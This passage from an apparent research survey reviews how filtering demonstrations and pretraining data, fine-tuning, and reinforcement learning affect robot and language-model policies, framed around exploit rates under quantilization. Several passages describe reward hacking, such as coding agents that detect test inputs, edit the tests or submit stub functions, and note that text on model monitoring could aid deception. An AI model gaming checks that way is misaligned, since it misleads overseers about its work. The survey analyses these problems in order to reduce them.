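A success check would have caught the dropped object, so this result doesn't contradict the gains from smoothness. But an exploit can pass a success check, and like the early release, it may be a single wrong action in an otherwise smooth demonstration. Filtering for smoothness therefore gives little reason to expect a lower ε. The evidence is limited, since Bedi used one task in a toy simulator and deliberately chose one family of defects that can't be detected from the actions alone.

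### Cloning the best-scoring fraction

Some experiments rank demonstrations by the reward itself, as Carey did with his proxies. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduces a model that predicts actions from a desired total reward, and compares it with cloning only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. In one simulated running task, the data came from an agent that was still learning. Cloning all of it scored 4.3 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, while cloning the top fractions scored 40.8, 40.9 and 41.1, respectively.

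Most of the gain therefore came from removing the worst 60%. A designer worried about exploits would prefer keeping the top 40% to keeping the top 10%, because it performs as well and can amplify an exploit at most 2.5-fold instead of 10-fold. The 2021 paper treats this kind of cloning as a diagnostic rather than a practical method, because finding the best cut requires trying the resulting policies in the environment. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) likewise found that cloning did best with the top 20–40% of the data.

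Deleting the worst demonstrations brings no such gain when most are already good. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) tested this with a real robot arm. On reaching, sliding and lifting, where 90% of the recorded attempts had gone well, deleting the worst tenth lowered the average score slightly, for example from 0.82 to 0.78 on lifting. On a harder pick-and-place task, the score was 0.82 with all the data, 0.79 with the top 70% and 0.72 with the top half. The error ranges overlap, but the average score was highest with the full data on all four tasks.

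*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) gives a theoretical guarantee for top-fraction cloning only when, from every state, the demonstrator has at least some minimum chance α of ending with a reward above the cut-off. Keeping only a fraction of the data also leaves fewer useful examples, because it discards whatever the other attempts showed about the environment.

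By Bayes' rule, keeping only the top-scoring demonstrations multiplies an action's probability in a given situation by at most 1/α, where α is the fraction of demonstrations kept in that situation. This can be much lower than the fraction kept overall. Suppose 100 demonstrations start with an object in an easy position and 100 with it in an awkward one, and the top 20 include 18 easy starts and two awkward ones. This keeps 10% of the data overall but only 2% of the awkward starts, so an exploit in those starts can become up to 50 times as likely. The clone also has only two examples of an awkward start to learn from.

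A learner that also practises on its own depends less on the demonstrators. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) sorted demonstrations of simulated control tasks by true reward and kept the best or worst 60–90%. It compared methods that learn what to aim for from the demonstrations and then practise in the simulator, rather than cloning the demonstrations. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, two of these methods still beat the best demonstrations in their training data as the quality of that data fell.

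But practice can also lead a policy to behave in ways outside the base distribution. On the full set of pole-balancing demonstrations, one of the methods, T-REX, earned 199 of a possible 200 points while moving the cart sideways much more than the demonstrators had. Few results in this literature come as close to measuring an exploit, because the task's reward doesn't account for the extra movement, which Shah and colleagues note the demonstrators might not accept.

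### How small errors compound

A policy trained to imitate demonstrations ends up in a situation slightly different from any in its training data when it makes a small mistake. Its next action is then less reliable and may take it further from that data. Roboticists call this compounding error. Flawless demonstrations don't show how to recover from mistakes, so a policy trained only on them has no examples to imitate once it drifts.

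Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, give a bound on the drift. Let d(t) be the KL divergence between the clone's actions and the expert's at step t, averaged over the situations the clone actually reaches. For a task of H steps, the divergence between the situations that the clone visits and those that the expert visits is at most

(1/H) × Σ (H − t) × d(t), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

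Early mistakes have the largest weight because they affect more later steps. Ordinary cloning reduces the divergence d(t) only in situations the expert visited, so d(t) can stay large in those only the clone reaches.

An invented example shows how the same filter can help in one test and hurt in another. A clone slips on 0.5% of the steps in a 200-step task and recovers from half of its slips, so it finishes 61% of the time. Filtering cuts slips to 0.1% of steps but removes every recovery from the data. The filtered clone therefore fails whenever it slips, but it slips so rarely that it finishes 82% of the time. Now suppose people also bump the robot on 1% of steps, and each clone recovers from bumps as often as it does from slips. Filtering doesn't prevent bumps, so the original clone now finishes 22% of the time and the filtered one 11%.

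Belkhale and colleagues tested something similar with a scripted expert that puts a square nut on a peg. They added random disturbances to the movement while recording 200 demonstrations, cloned the expert, and varied the disturbances again in the test. The table gives the success rates.

| Disturbance during recording | Test at 0.05 | Test at 0.2 | Test at 0.3 | Test at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
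| 0.05 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 12.0% | 7.3% |
| 0.1 | 69.7% | 57.3% | 50.3% | 22.7% |
| 0.2 | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74.3% | 50.3% |
| 0.3 | 47.0% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 38.7% |
| 0.4 | 31.3% | 48.3% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

The clone trained on demonstrations with the least disturbance deteriorated most as disturbances grew in testing, and it did not perform best even in the calmest test. Moderate disturbances during the demonstrations forced the expert to correct its course, which gave the clone corrections to copy. Stronger disturbances during the demonstrations lowered success again, probably because 200 demonstrations were too few to cover so many situations.

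Variety helps less when it comes from the demonstrator's inconsistency. In a simpler task, where a point had to move around an obstacle, the team produced the same spread of situations either by disturbing the movement or by adding random errors to the expert's actions. With ten demonstrations, the clones succeeded 98% of the time when the movement was disturbed and 79% when the actions contained errors. With 1,000 demonstrations, the first figure was still 98% and the second rose to 92%, since the random errors largely average out. Inconsistent actions therefore do the most harm when data is scarce, which is also when strict filtering is most tempting. Carey's smallest kept samples would have had this problem too.

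### Restoring recoveries

One response is to collect demonstrations of recovery deliberately. DAgger, an older method that *PGDG* (2026) summarises, asks the expert what to do in situations the learner itself has reached. *RaC* (2025) treats recovery as a separate skill for people to demonstrate. *EgoRecovery* (2026) has people set up one failure after another and film themselves correcting each with their own hands, because recording on a robot is too slow to cover the many ways to fail.

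*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a robotics competition, measures the benefit of adding recovery data. Its original demonstrations contained almost no recoveries, and a single failed grasp ended many attempts. The team saved the simulator's state when the policy failed and generated recoveries from those points. This data raised success at turning on a radio from about 50% to 60–75%. In the picture-hanging task, it fixed the targeted failure but not the whole task. As the main training run continued, the ordinary policy closed most of the gap without recovery data, so the team thought such data was probably most useful for undertrained models.

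### Familiar tasks and new situations

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) studied robots with a safety filter that corrects their movements to avoid collisions. The filter made a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations safer, but it also pushed the robot into states that those demonstrations hardly covered, and the robot then failed its task. On one task, a policy trained only on ordinary demonstrations scored 0.05. Training on 100 ordinary demonstrations of that task and 100 varied ones from another task raised the score to 0.65.

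The experimenters also tested new types of obstacle and new obstacle positions. Without the filter, safety fell, especially in these unfamiliar arrangements, so the filter was still needed even with varied data. When someone combines two forms of curation, a base of flawless demonstrations may work well until an output check starts to reject its actions.

*Geometric Entropy* (2026) reports that performance first rises and then falls as the paths in the demonstrations become more diverse. Belkhale and colleagues found a similar pattern with disturbances. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) compares choosing demonstrations for diversity with choosing them for quality, and predicts that choosing for quality will work better when a dataset mixes good and bad demonstrations.

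On a familiar task, narrowing helps most when it removes shaking, contradictory actions or methods that the robot can't copy, and when many of the demonstrators are beginners. It is likely to leave gaps in coverage when it removes whole situations, such as awkward starting positions or the moments after a slip. Ranking demonstrations by total reward, duration or smoothness can have both effects, because difficult situations produce low scores even when the person handles them well. Keeping only experts' demonstrations can also leave gaps if the experts seldom end up in difficult situations.

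A designer can reduce this conflict by comparing actions with others taken in the same situation and by filtering parts of demonstrations instead of whole ones. Chen and colleagues deleted short segments on the peg task and got 93.4% success, compared with 94.4% when they deleted whole demonstrations. Filtering segments could remove a slip and keep the recovery that followed, but they did not test whether their filter did this or whether the resulting policy handled disturbances better.

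## Language-model experiments that filter the pretraining data

Most of the robot experiments had a few hundred demonstrations, so deleting half of them could leave too few to learn from. A language model gets its first base distribution from pretraining, where it learns to predict an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Developers can delete far more of this text before too little is left. Quality filters remove spam, advertisements and fragments, and they often improve a model even when they delete most of the text. Hazard filters remove material such as abuse or information that would help someone make a weapon. How much a model loses from a hazard filter depends on what else the deleted text would have taught it.

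### Selecting text for quality

Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, compared 22 methods of selecting text from C4, a cleaned web dataset of 184 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained T5 models, an older Google design, with 60 million and 800 million parameters. Every model processed 524 billion tokens, so training on a tenth of C4 meant going through each text about 28 times, compared with about three times for the full dataset.

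One method samples for coverage by estimating how many similar texts C4 contains for each text and picking those with fewer more often. Another asks a language model to judge whether each text is well formatted, informative and free of harmful content, and keeps the texts with the highest probability of a "yes". A third uses a classifier to keep texts that resemble sources known to be good. A fourth, perplexity filtering, keeps the texts that another language model predicts most easily.

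The table shows some of the results for the larger model. Effective size is the number of parameters a model trained on all of C4 would need to perform as well.

| Training text | Share of C4 | Effective size | General knowledge | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 800 million | 40.7 | 73.0 |
| Random sample | 10% | 713 million | 41.8 | 71.5 |
| Coverage sampling | 10% | 802 million | 42.6 | 70.6 |
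| Language-model judge | 10% | 1.5 billion | 44.2 | 78.2 |
| Resemblance to good sources | 10% | 797 million | 40.5 | 65.4 |
| Perplexity filter | 10% | 301 million | 36.8 | 60.9 |

Coverage sampling matched the full dataset on average, and the judge clearly beat the full dataset. But strict filtering by perplexity, which was the wrong criterion, did much worse than choosing at random. The perplexity filter tended to keep repetitive text and questions without answers. It also rejected a detailed account of an art installation in Manchester, probably because of its uncommon combinations of words. Rejecting text for being unusual reduced the model's effective size by more than half.

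Different judge models often disagreed about individual texts, but the T5 models trained on their selections performed about equally well, so many different 10% subsets of C4 seem to be good enough. When the filter kept 60% or more of the data, several methods that need less compute did nearly as well as the judge. Google's Gemma 3 team later used a variant of the judge to reduce the share of low-quality text in pretraining.

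Average performance can hide losses in particular subjects. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered data. Their quality filter scores web pages by how closely they resemble sources such as books and Wikipedia, and their toxicity filter deletes pages that a classifier rates as profane, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit. The table gives the change in average question-answering performance compared with a model trained on all of C4.

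| Filter | Share of text kept | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, medium | 73% | +1.2% |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7% |
| Toxicity, mild | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity, medium | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7% |

The mildest quality filter raised performance on academic and biomedical questions by more than 6%, although the classifier rates text in those fields as low quality. Performance on questions about books fell by 2.2% with the mildest filter and 6.7% with the strictest, although the classifier rates books highly. An operator could not have predicted either effect from the quality scores. The quality filters also made the models more likely to produce toxic text, so a base model trained on higher-quality text isn't necessarily safer.

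Longpre and colleagues also removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile, a dataset assembled from 22 sources. Removing academic papers, 13% of the text, didn't hurt performance on academic questions. Removing general web pages, 27% of the text, lowered it by 5.9%. They suggest that web pages and books already cover many academic topics. This overlap limits how much filtering hurts performance, but it also means that a model may still learn hazardous material from other sources after one source is deleted.

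### When good text runs out

A small set of good examples becomes less useful each time a model trains on it. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) measures this with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, so the figures may not carry over to language models. A standard filter kept the 10% of 128 million image-caption pairs whose captions best matched the images.

After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. By then, each selected pair had appeared about ten times. After about 450 million examples, or 35 appearances of each selected pair, a model trained on the unfiltered pairs became more accurate than the one trained on the selected pairs.

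The paper assumes that an example's usefulness halves after every τ repeats, so that k repeats multiply it by

(1/2)^(k/τ).

Suppose a selected pair starts out three times as useful as an ordinary one, and τ is 10. After about 16 repeats, a new ordinary pair is more useful than repeating the selected one again. The best filtering strictness therefore depends on the length of training. With a budget of 32 million examples, keeping the top 10–20% worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst. With 640 million, the order reversed.

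A CLIP model learns by comparing images and captions across pairs. The number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of pairs, so a larger pool may stay useful through more repeats. Text for language models may stop being useful sooner. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* cites a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that repeating text more than about four times adds little compared with new text.

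The T5 models nevertheless did well after seeing the judge's selection 28 times. Since even a random tenth of C4 was almost as good as the whole, 18 billion tokens probably contained most of what a model of that size could learn from C4. A larger model with a longer training run would probably need more distinct text, and the judge's advantage at 10% might then shrink or disappear. That would be a problem for a designer who wants a base made only of vetted experts' writing, because the supply of such writing doesn't grow with the model.

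### Removing a hazardous subject

Filters for hazardous content have worked best when the target is a well-defined body of facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and tested them with questions on related but harmless topics, such as methods for modifying viruses.

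The first stage of their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from 24,453 documents on these topics. The strong version deleted every flagged document, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a final phase with more specialised text. A weaker version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a trained classifier, which cleared nearly half of them.

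In a test where the model rated each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated skills, such as common sense and reading comprehension. They report only minor effects overall on their tests of general ability, which included ordinary school and college biology. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

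The models were weaker than others of their size because the team trained them only until the unfiltered one could answer half of a standard set of questions. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that deleting so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. The filter removed facts but left the models able to use them, since filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

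### Deleting tokens instead of documents

Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. If one document in ten contains such a passage, and the passage makes up 5% of the document, deleting those documents removes 10% of all text, nearly all of it harmless. Deleting only the passages removes 0.5%.

Deleting only the documents that are mostly about an unwanted subject would leave passages about it in other documents, and a model can learn from them. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

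The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version of the filter, the model still saw the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

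Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with deleting whole documents by training models with 521 million parameters after removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods worsened predictions of medical text by the same amount, token filtering worsened predictions of biology papers less.

The effect was largest in the 1.8-billion-parameter models. After token replacement, the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no visible effect on other subjects.

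These results depend on accurate labels, and the filter became much less effective when the researchers flipped a small share of them. An operator with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting more text, since a large model can still learn most wanted skills from what remains. But stricter filters lowered performance in every subject, and the models tested had at most 521 million parameters. Filtering became more effective as models grew within the range tested, but Rathi and Radford warn that a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses.

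Token replacement also made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the filtered model refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think this is because the filtered model only had to distinguish words it had learned from words it had not. They expect toxicity to be harder to recognise after filtering, because toxic writing uses words that also appear in harmless training text.

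### Removing toxic text

Longpre and colleagues' strictest toxicity filter deleted 39% of C4. A model trained on the remaining text produced less toxic text, but it was worse at recognising toxicity, and its average question-answering performance fell by 2.7%. The researchers note that having less training text may have caused the fall, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because performance rose when their quality filter deleted 54% of C4.

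The content of the deleted documents probably mattered too. Documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores on average. Books contain a lot of profanity and sex but also long passages of well-edited prose, and a filter that deletes whole documents removes both.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, separated these effects by adding toxic text instead of deleting it. They trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the total. The amount of clean text was fixed, so no result could come from having less of it.

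They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. Steering finds a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes toxic from harmless text, and shifts the activity away from the toxic end while the model writes. Preference training makes the model more likely to produce the better of two answers. The table shows toxicity from 0 to 100, with prediction error on ordinary text in brackets. Higher is worse for both.

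| Later treatment | Clean text only | With 10% forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Preference training | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

Without treatment, the model whose pretraining data included the forum posts was more toxic than the clean model. With any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. Weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did less damage to its predictions. Strong steering almost eliminated its toxicity but damaged its predictions considerably. After steering, toxicity was lowest when forum posts made up about 10% of the pretraining data, and it rose again at higher shares.

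Li and colleagues explain this by entanglement. A network has to represent more features of text than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. They measure a feature's entanglement by its greatest overlap with any other feature, from 0 for independent directions to 1 for identical ones. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature with few training examples was more entangled than the rest, and adding examples reduced its entanglement towards theirs.

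If toxicity is rare in the training text, the model's internal direction for it may overlap with the directions for harmless concepts, so steering away from toxicity disturbs those concepts too. Simple classifiers that read Olmo's internal activity identified toxic text more accurately when the training data had included forum posts. This is consistent with the explanation, but the toy network doesn't prove that the same thing happened in Olmo.

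Clean text is still better for a designer who samples directly from the pretrained model, because the forum posts help only after a second step. If a second step is planned, deleting every bad example may make that step harder, which is one argument for labelling bad examples instead.

### Why exploits may be harder to remove

Filtering out content seems to harm a model more when that content is closely tied to skills worth keeping. Few ordinary tasks require detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, and that knowledge comes from a small share of documents. Toxic writing, however, uses everyday words and appears in novels as well as in abuse. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise facts, such as scientific ones, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a readiness to help with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge.

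None of these experiments counted exploits, so this is an inference, but many exploits probably resemble toxicity more than virology in this respect. To write a program that passes a set of tests honestly, a coding agent has to read the tests, understand what they expect and edit files. The same skills allow it to write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or to change the tests themselves. Deleting everything about software testing might make such cheating rarer, but it would also make the agent a worse programmer, so the good-enough mass g would fall along with the exploit rate ε, perhaps by a larger factor.

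An action can also be an exploit in one task and good work in another. Programmers often write a stand-in function that always returns the same value, to test the rest of a program before the real function is ready. It becomes an exploit when an agent submits it as the finished function. A filter that labels documents or tokens can't tell these cases apart, because the text doesn't show what task a later user will set. Rathi and Radford describe a similar difficulty with information that has both good and bad uses, where developers care more about what the model does than what it can do.

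A model can also find an exploit that never appeared in its training text. A model is unlikely to work out the properties of a virus for itself, but a shortcut may be visible in the task. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could use hazardous facts that were in the prompt, and a coding agent often has the tests in its prompt. Carey's reinforcement learners discovered their exploits by trial and error, without any text.

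Some exploits depend on specific facts, such as a bug in a particular testing program. Deleting descriptions of the bug might work as well as deleting virology text did, with as little loss of other capabilities. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to text about how developers test and monitor models, which a model could use to deceive its developers, but they didn't test this.

Filtering some accounts of cheating out of the pretraining text might also help a quantilizer by lowering ε without reducing programming skill. The toxicity results suggest the reduction could be small. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, leaving out the forum posts lowered the untreated model's toxicity by 16% on the test in the table and by 32% on a second test. If ε fell by only 16%, a 16% fall in g would cancel the benefit. A direct test would require deleting accounts of cheating before pretraining,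 then counting exploits and honest successes on the same tasks, including tasks where the shortcut is visible in the prompt.

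## Fine-tuning on chosen demonstrations and the yield of repeated sampling

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen demonstrations. Vetting is more practical at this stage because people can read thousands of examples but not billions of web pages. Fine-tuning usually makes a single answer more likely to be right, but it can also make right answers to hard problems so rare that an operator has to sample many more answers to find one.

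### What repeated sampling measures

Suppose an automatic checker recognises correct answers, and each draw is correct with probability p. The operator needs 1/p draws on average to get a correct answer. If every correct answer is good enough and no exploit passes the checker, p is the good-enough mass g for that problem. To return only correct answers, a quantilizer has to set q = p, so the average number of draws needed measures how strict the selection has to be.

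For one problem, pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single sample is correct. Researchers usually report the average over many problems. At N = 1 this average provides little information about hard problems, but at N = 1,000 it depends almost entirely on them, since even a problem with p = 0.5% then has a 99% chance of being solved.

If fine-tuning raises p on every problem, pass@N rises at every N. A fine-tuned model can do better at N = 1 and worse at large N only if p has fallen on some problems. For example, a base model might have p = 10% on every problem, and fine-tuning might raise p to 50% on half of them and lower it to 0.1% on the rest.

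| Draws per problem | Solved before fine-tuning | Solved after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

The curves cross between six and seven draws. Suppose some exploits do pass the checker, and fine-tuning on vetted demonstrations cuts their rate from 0.1% to 0.01%. An operator who draws until the checker accepts an answer gets an exploit 1% of the time with the base model. With the fine-tuned model, the operator gets one 0.02% of the time on the easy half and 9% on the hard half. Fine-tuning fails the break-even condition on the hard half because g fell a hundredfold there and ε only tenfold.

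### Longer training on the same demonstrations

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open base model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, and tested it on 500 others. The model had to answer without written reasoning. The table shows pass@N after each pass through the training data.

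| Passes through the data | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 256 | N = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

If the final model had a 7.4% chance of solving each problem on every draw, 16 draws would solve 71% of the problems. The 16 draws solved only 22.9%, so most of the correct answers came from a minority of problems. Llama-3 70B showed the same pattern, with pass@256 falling from 68.8% to 44.2%.

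After one pass of fine-tuning, 256 draws solved 65.2% of the problems, but after four passes even 4,000 draws solved slightly fewer. Matching the earlier coverage therefore takes about 16 times as many draws, which in the worst case cancels a 16-fold cut in the exploit rate.

The cause appears to be overconfidence. Ordinary training minimizes −log p for the demonstrated answer, so it keeps raising p even when the model already gives that answer a high probability. The model also came to assign more probability to its top answer on test problems, although only a small share of its most confident answers were right. Repeated sampling then mostly returns the same wrong answer. Late in the first pass through the training data, further training on the easiest problems was already lowering test performance at N = 256. This is a risk for curation because reviewers who keep only demonstrations they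 can confidently check may keep mostly easy ones.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues also tried training on a different quantity,

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N),

which is small once at least one of N draws is likely to give the demonstrated answer. With N = 256, training pushes towards that answer with 58% of the usual force when p is 1/256, and with 0.03% when p is 4%. This limited the overconfidence and raised pass@N at large N. But each model did best when the N used in training was close to the N used in testing, and no single setting was best throughout.

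The problem was much milder when the demonstrations included worked solutions. With ordinary training, pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one pass to 61.7% after three, then dipped to 60.9% after five, which could be chance. The modified training reached 64.3% after five passes, but its pass@1 was lower, at 7.8% instead of 9.9%.

A further test used the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Without written reasoning, pass@4,000 fell from 80.5% after one training pass to 35.8% after four. But picking numbers at random would score about 98% with 4,000 draws, so this result measures how widely the model guesses more than how well it does mathematics. Guessing probably also inflates the MATH figures, though less, since those answers are more varied in form.

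Training on worked solutions didn't prevent the problem in smaller models. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Pass@1 kept improving over ten epochs, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. Success rates on individual test problems, measured from 100 answers to each, moved towards 0 and 1, as in the invented example.

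They relate this to a bound. Let m be the average chance of failure in one draw, and v the variance of that chance across problems. Average pass@N is then at most

1 − (m² + v)^(N/2).

The formula is exact for two draws, so greater variance lowers pass@2 if average success stays the same. For larger N, the formula gives only an upper bound, which can be far above the true value. In the invented example, the upper bound for ten draws rises from 65% to 91%, while actual pass@10 falls from 65% to 50%.

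Their remedy is to average the weights of two copies of the model, one saved early in fine-tuning and one saved late. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late copy and a higher pass@N than the early one. On MATH problems, it did 5–7% better than the late copy when a reward model or a majority vote chose the final answer. Both copies were trained on the same demonstrations, so much of the drop in pass@N came from the length of training rather than from gaps in the demonstrations. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, also raised pass@N but lowered pass@1.

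Repeated sampling loses some of its yield by drawing the same answer more than once. For one small model, four draws included a correct answer 67% of the time, while its four most probable distinct answers would have included one 83% of the time. The effect varies with the model and data. When Dang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, its answers to AIME problems became less varied, but Pass@N didn't fall. It only grew more slowly.

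### A loss that average error can hide

Developers usually track training by measuring how well the model predicts demonstrations. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) show that this measure can improve while best-of-N performance gets worse. They define the coverage profile as the share of wanted answers that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the wanted distribution. If the model assigns zero probability to 1% of the wanted answers, the profile is about 1% at large N, whereas the coverage coefficient is infinite.

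When a checker recognises every success, the coverage profile provably determines, up to constant factors, how far best-of-N falls short of the target distribution. In a graph-reasoning task, the model's KL divergence from the data fell throughout training, but its coverage at large N eventually got worse. KL divergence averages over all answers, so improvement on common answers can outweigh losses on rare ones.

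A small KL divergence still gives some protection, because the share of badly covered answers is at most

KL/ln(N/e),

where e is about 2.718. With a divergence of 2 nats, this is 34% for a thousand draws and 16% for a million. *The Coverage Principle* proves better guarantees for the kind of training that language models receive, but only relative to the training data, so the data must cover the task. If the data gives a correct answer 10% of the time, the model's shortfall relative to the data can count up to ten times over on the task. By the same reasoning, curation that cut this 10% to 1% would raise the multiplier to 100.

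### Reinforcement learning and the base it starts from

A policy that makes better single choices can be a worse source of candidates. Silver and colleagues' 2016 paper on AlphaGo, the program that beat a professional at Go, compared two networks for proposing moves. The first predicted the moves of strong human players. The second started as a copy of the first, improved by playing against versions of itself, and beat the first in more than 80% of games. Yet the full program, which searched through many continuations, played better with the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggested that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on the single best one. The human-trained network learned from strong players, so choosing skilled demonstrators doesn't have to remove useful variety.

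*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reversal in language models. The study compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewards answers an automatic checker accepts. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models for mathematics were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

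The trained models did better with one draw, but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of draws. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 draws. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. With a penalty for departing from the original model, pass@1 was about the same as without it, and pass@128 was much lower.

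A theoretical result by Dang and colleagues suggests how this can happen. They consider a learner that chooses among several equally rewarded actions and one unrewarded action. Without a penalty, standard methods eventually assign all probability to a single rewarded action, because each chance success makes that action more likely to be tried again. With a penalty, the learner keeps the rewarded actions in their original proportions if it converges. If one of the rewarded actions is an exploit, training without the penalty may converge on it, while training that converges with the penalty leaves the ratio ε/g unchanged.

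Later papers disagree on whether reinforcement learning can add correct answers that the base model lacks. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 draws became solvable, but growing losses on other problems offset these gains as training continued. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower it.

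*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training helps when the model's most common answer is correct, and hurts when the model produces the correct answer but produces a wrong one more often. Its evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training has no success to reinforce on a problem with no correct attempts. Çağatan and Zhao's models had this problem in Boat Race, where they never sampled a full lap. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. A fall in average pass@256 therefore means that the operator can now find correct answers to fewer problems, but the model may still have learned something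 new.

Demonstrations from a stronger model had a different effect. Yue and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's long written solutions, and it beat the original at every N they tested. Fine-tuning on chosen demonstrations can therefore raise g on hard problems as well as easy ones, if the demonstrations show how to solve them. But the fine-tuned model may copy the teacher's habits as well as its methods. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a close relative of this teacher, had the 13.9% exploit rate reported in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

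### Whether the lost variety was worth keeping

Answers can become less varied without losing useful information. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, studied models after alignment, the training that turns a base model into a helpful assistant. They found that variety appears to fall largely because aligned models give fewer irrelevant and unhelpful replies, and because a single longer reply may cover what the base model would spread over several. They found little evidence that alignment suppresses useful information.

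This finding concerns assistant-style replies, where one reply can present several views. Merging views can't explain a loss on a mathematics problem with one answer. Quality control can't explain a fall in pass@N either, because removing wrong answers alone would raise it.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested the quality-control explanation on 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, both among all answers and among only the correct ones. On IFEval, which tests instructions about format and content, 83% of the fall in variety remained among correct answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, 38% remained. Removing wrong answers therefore explains most of the fall on MBPP but little of it on IFEval.

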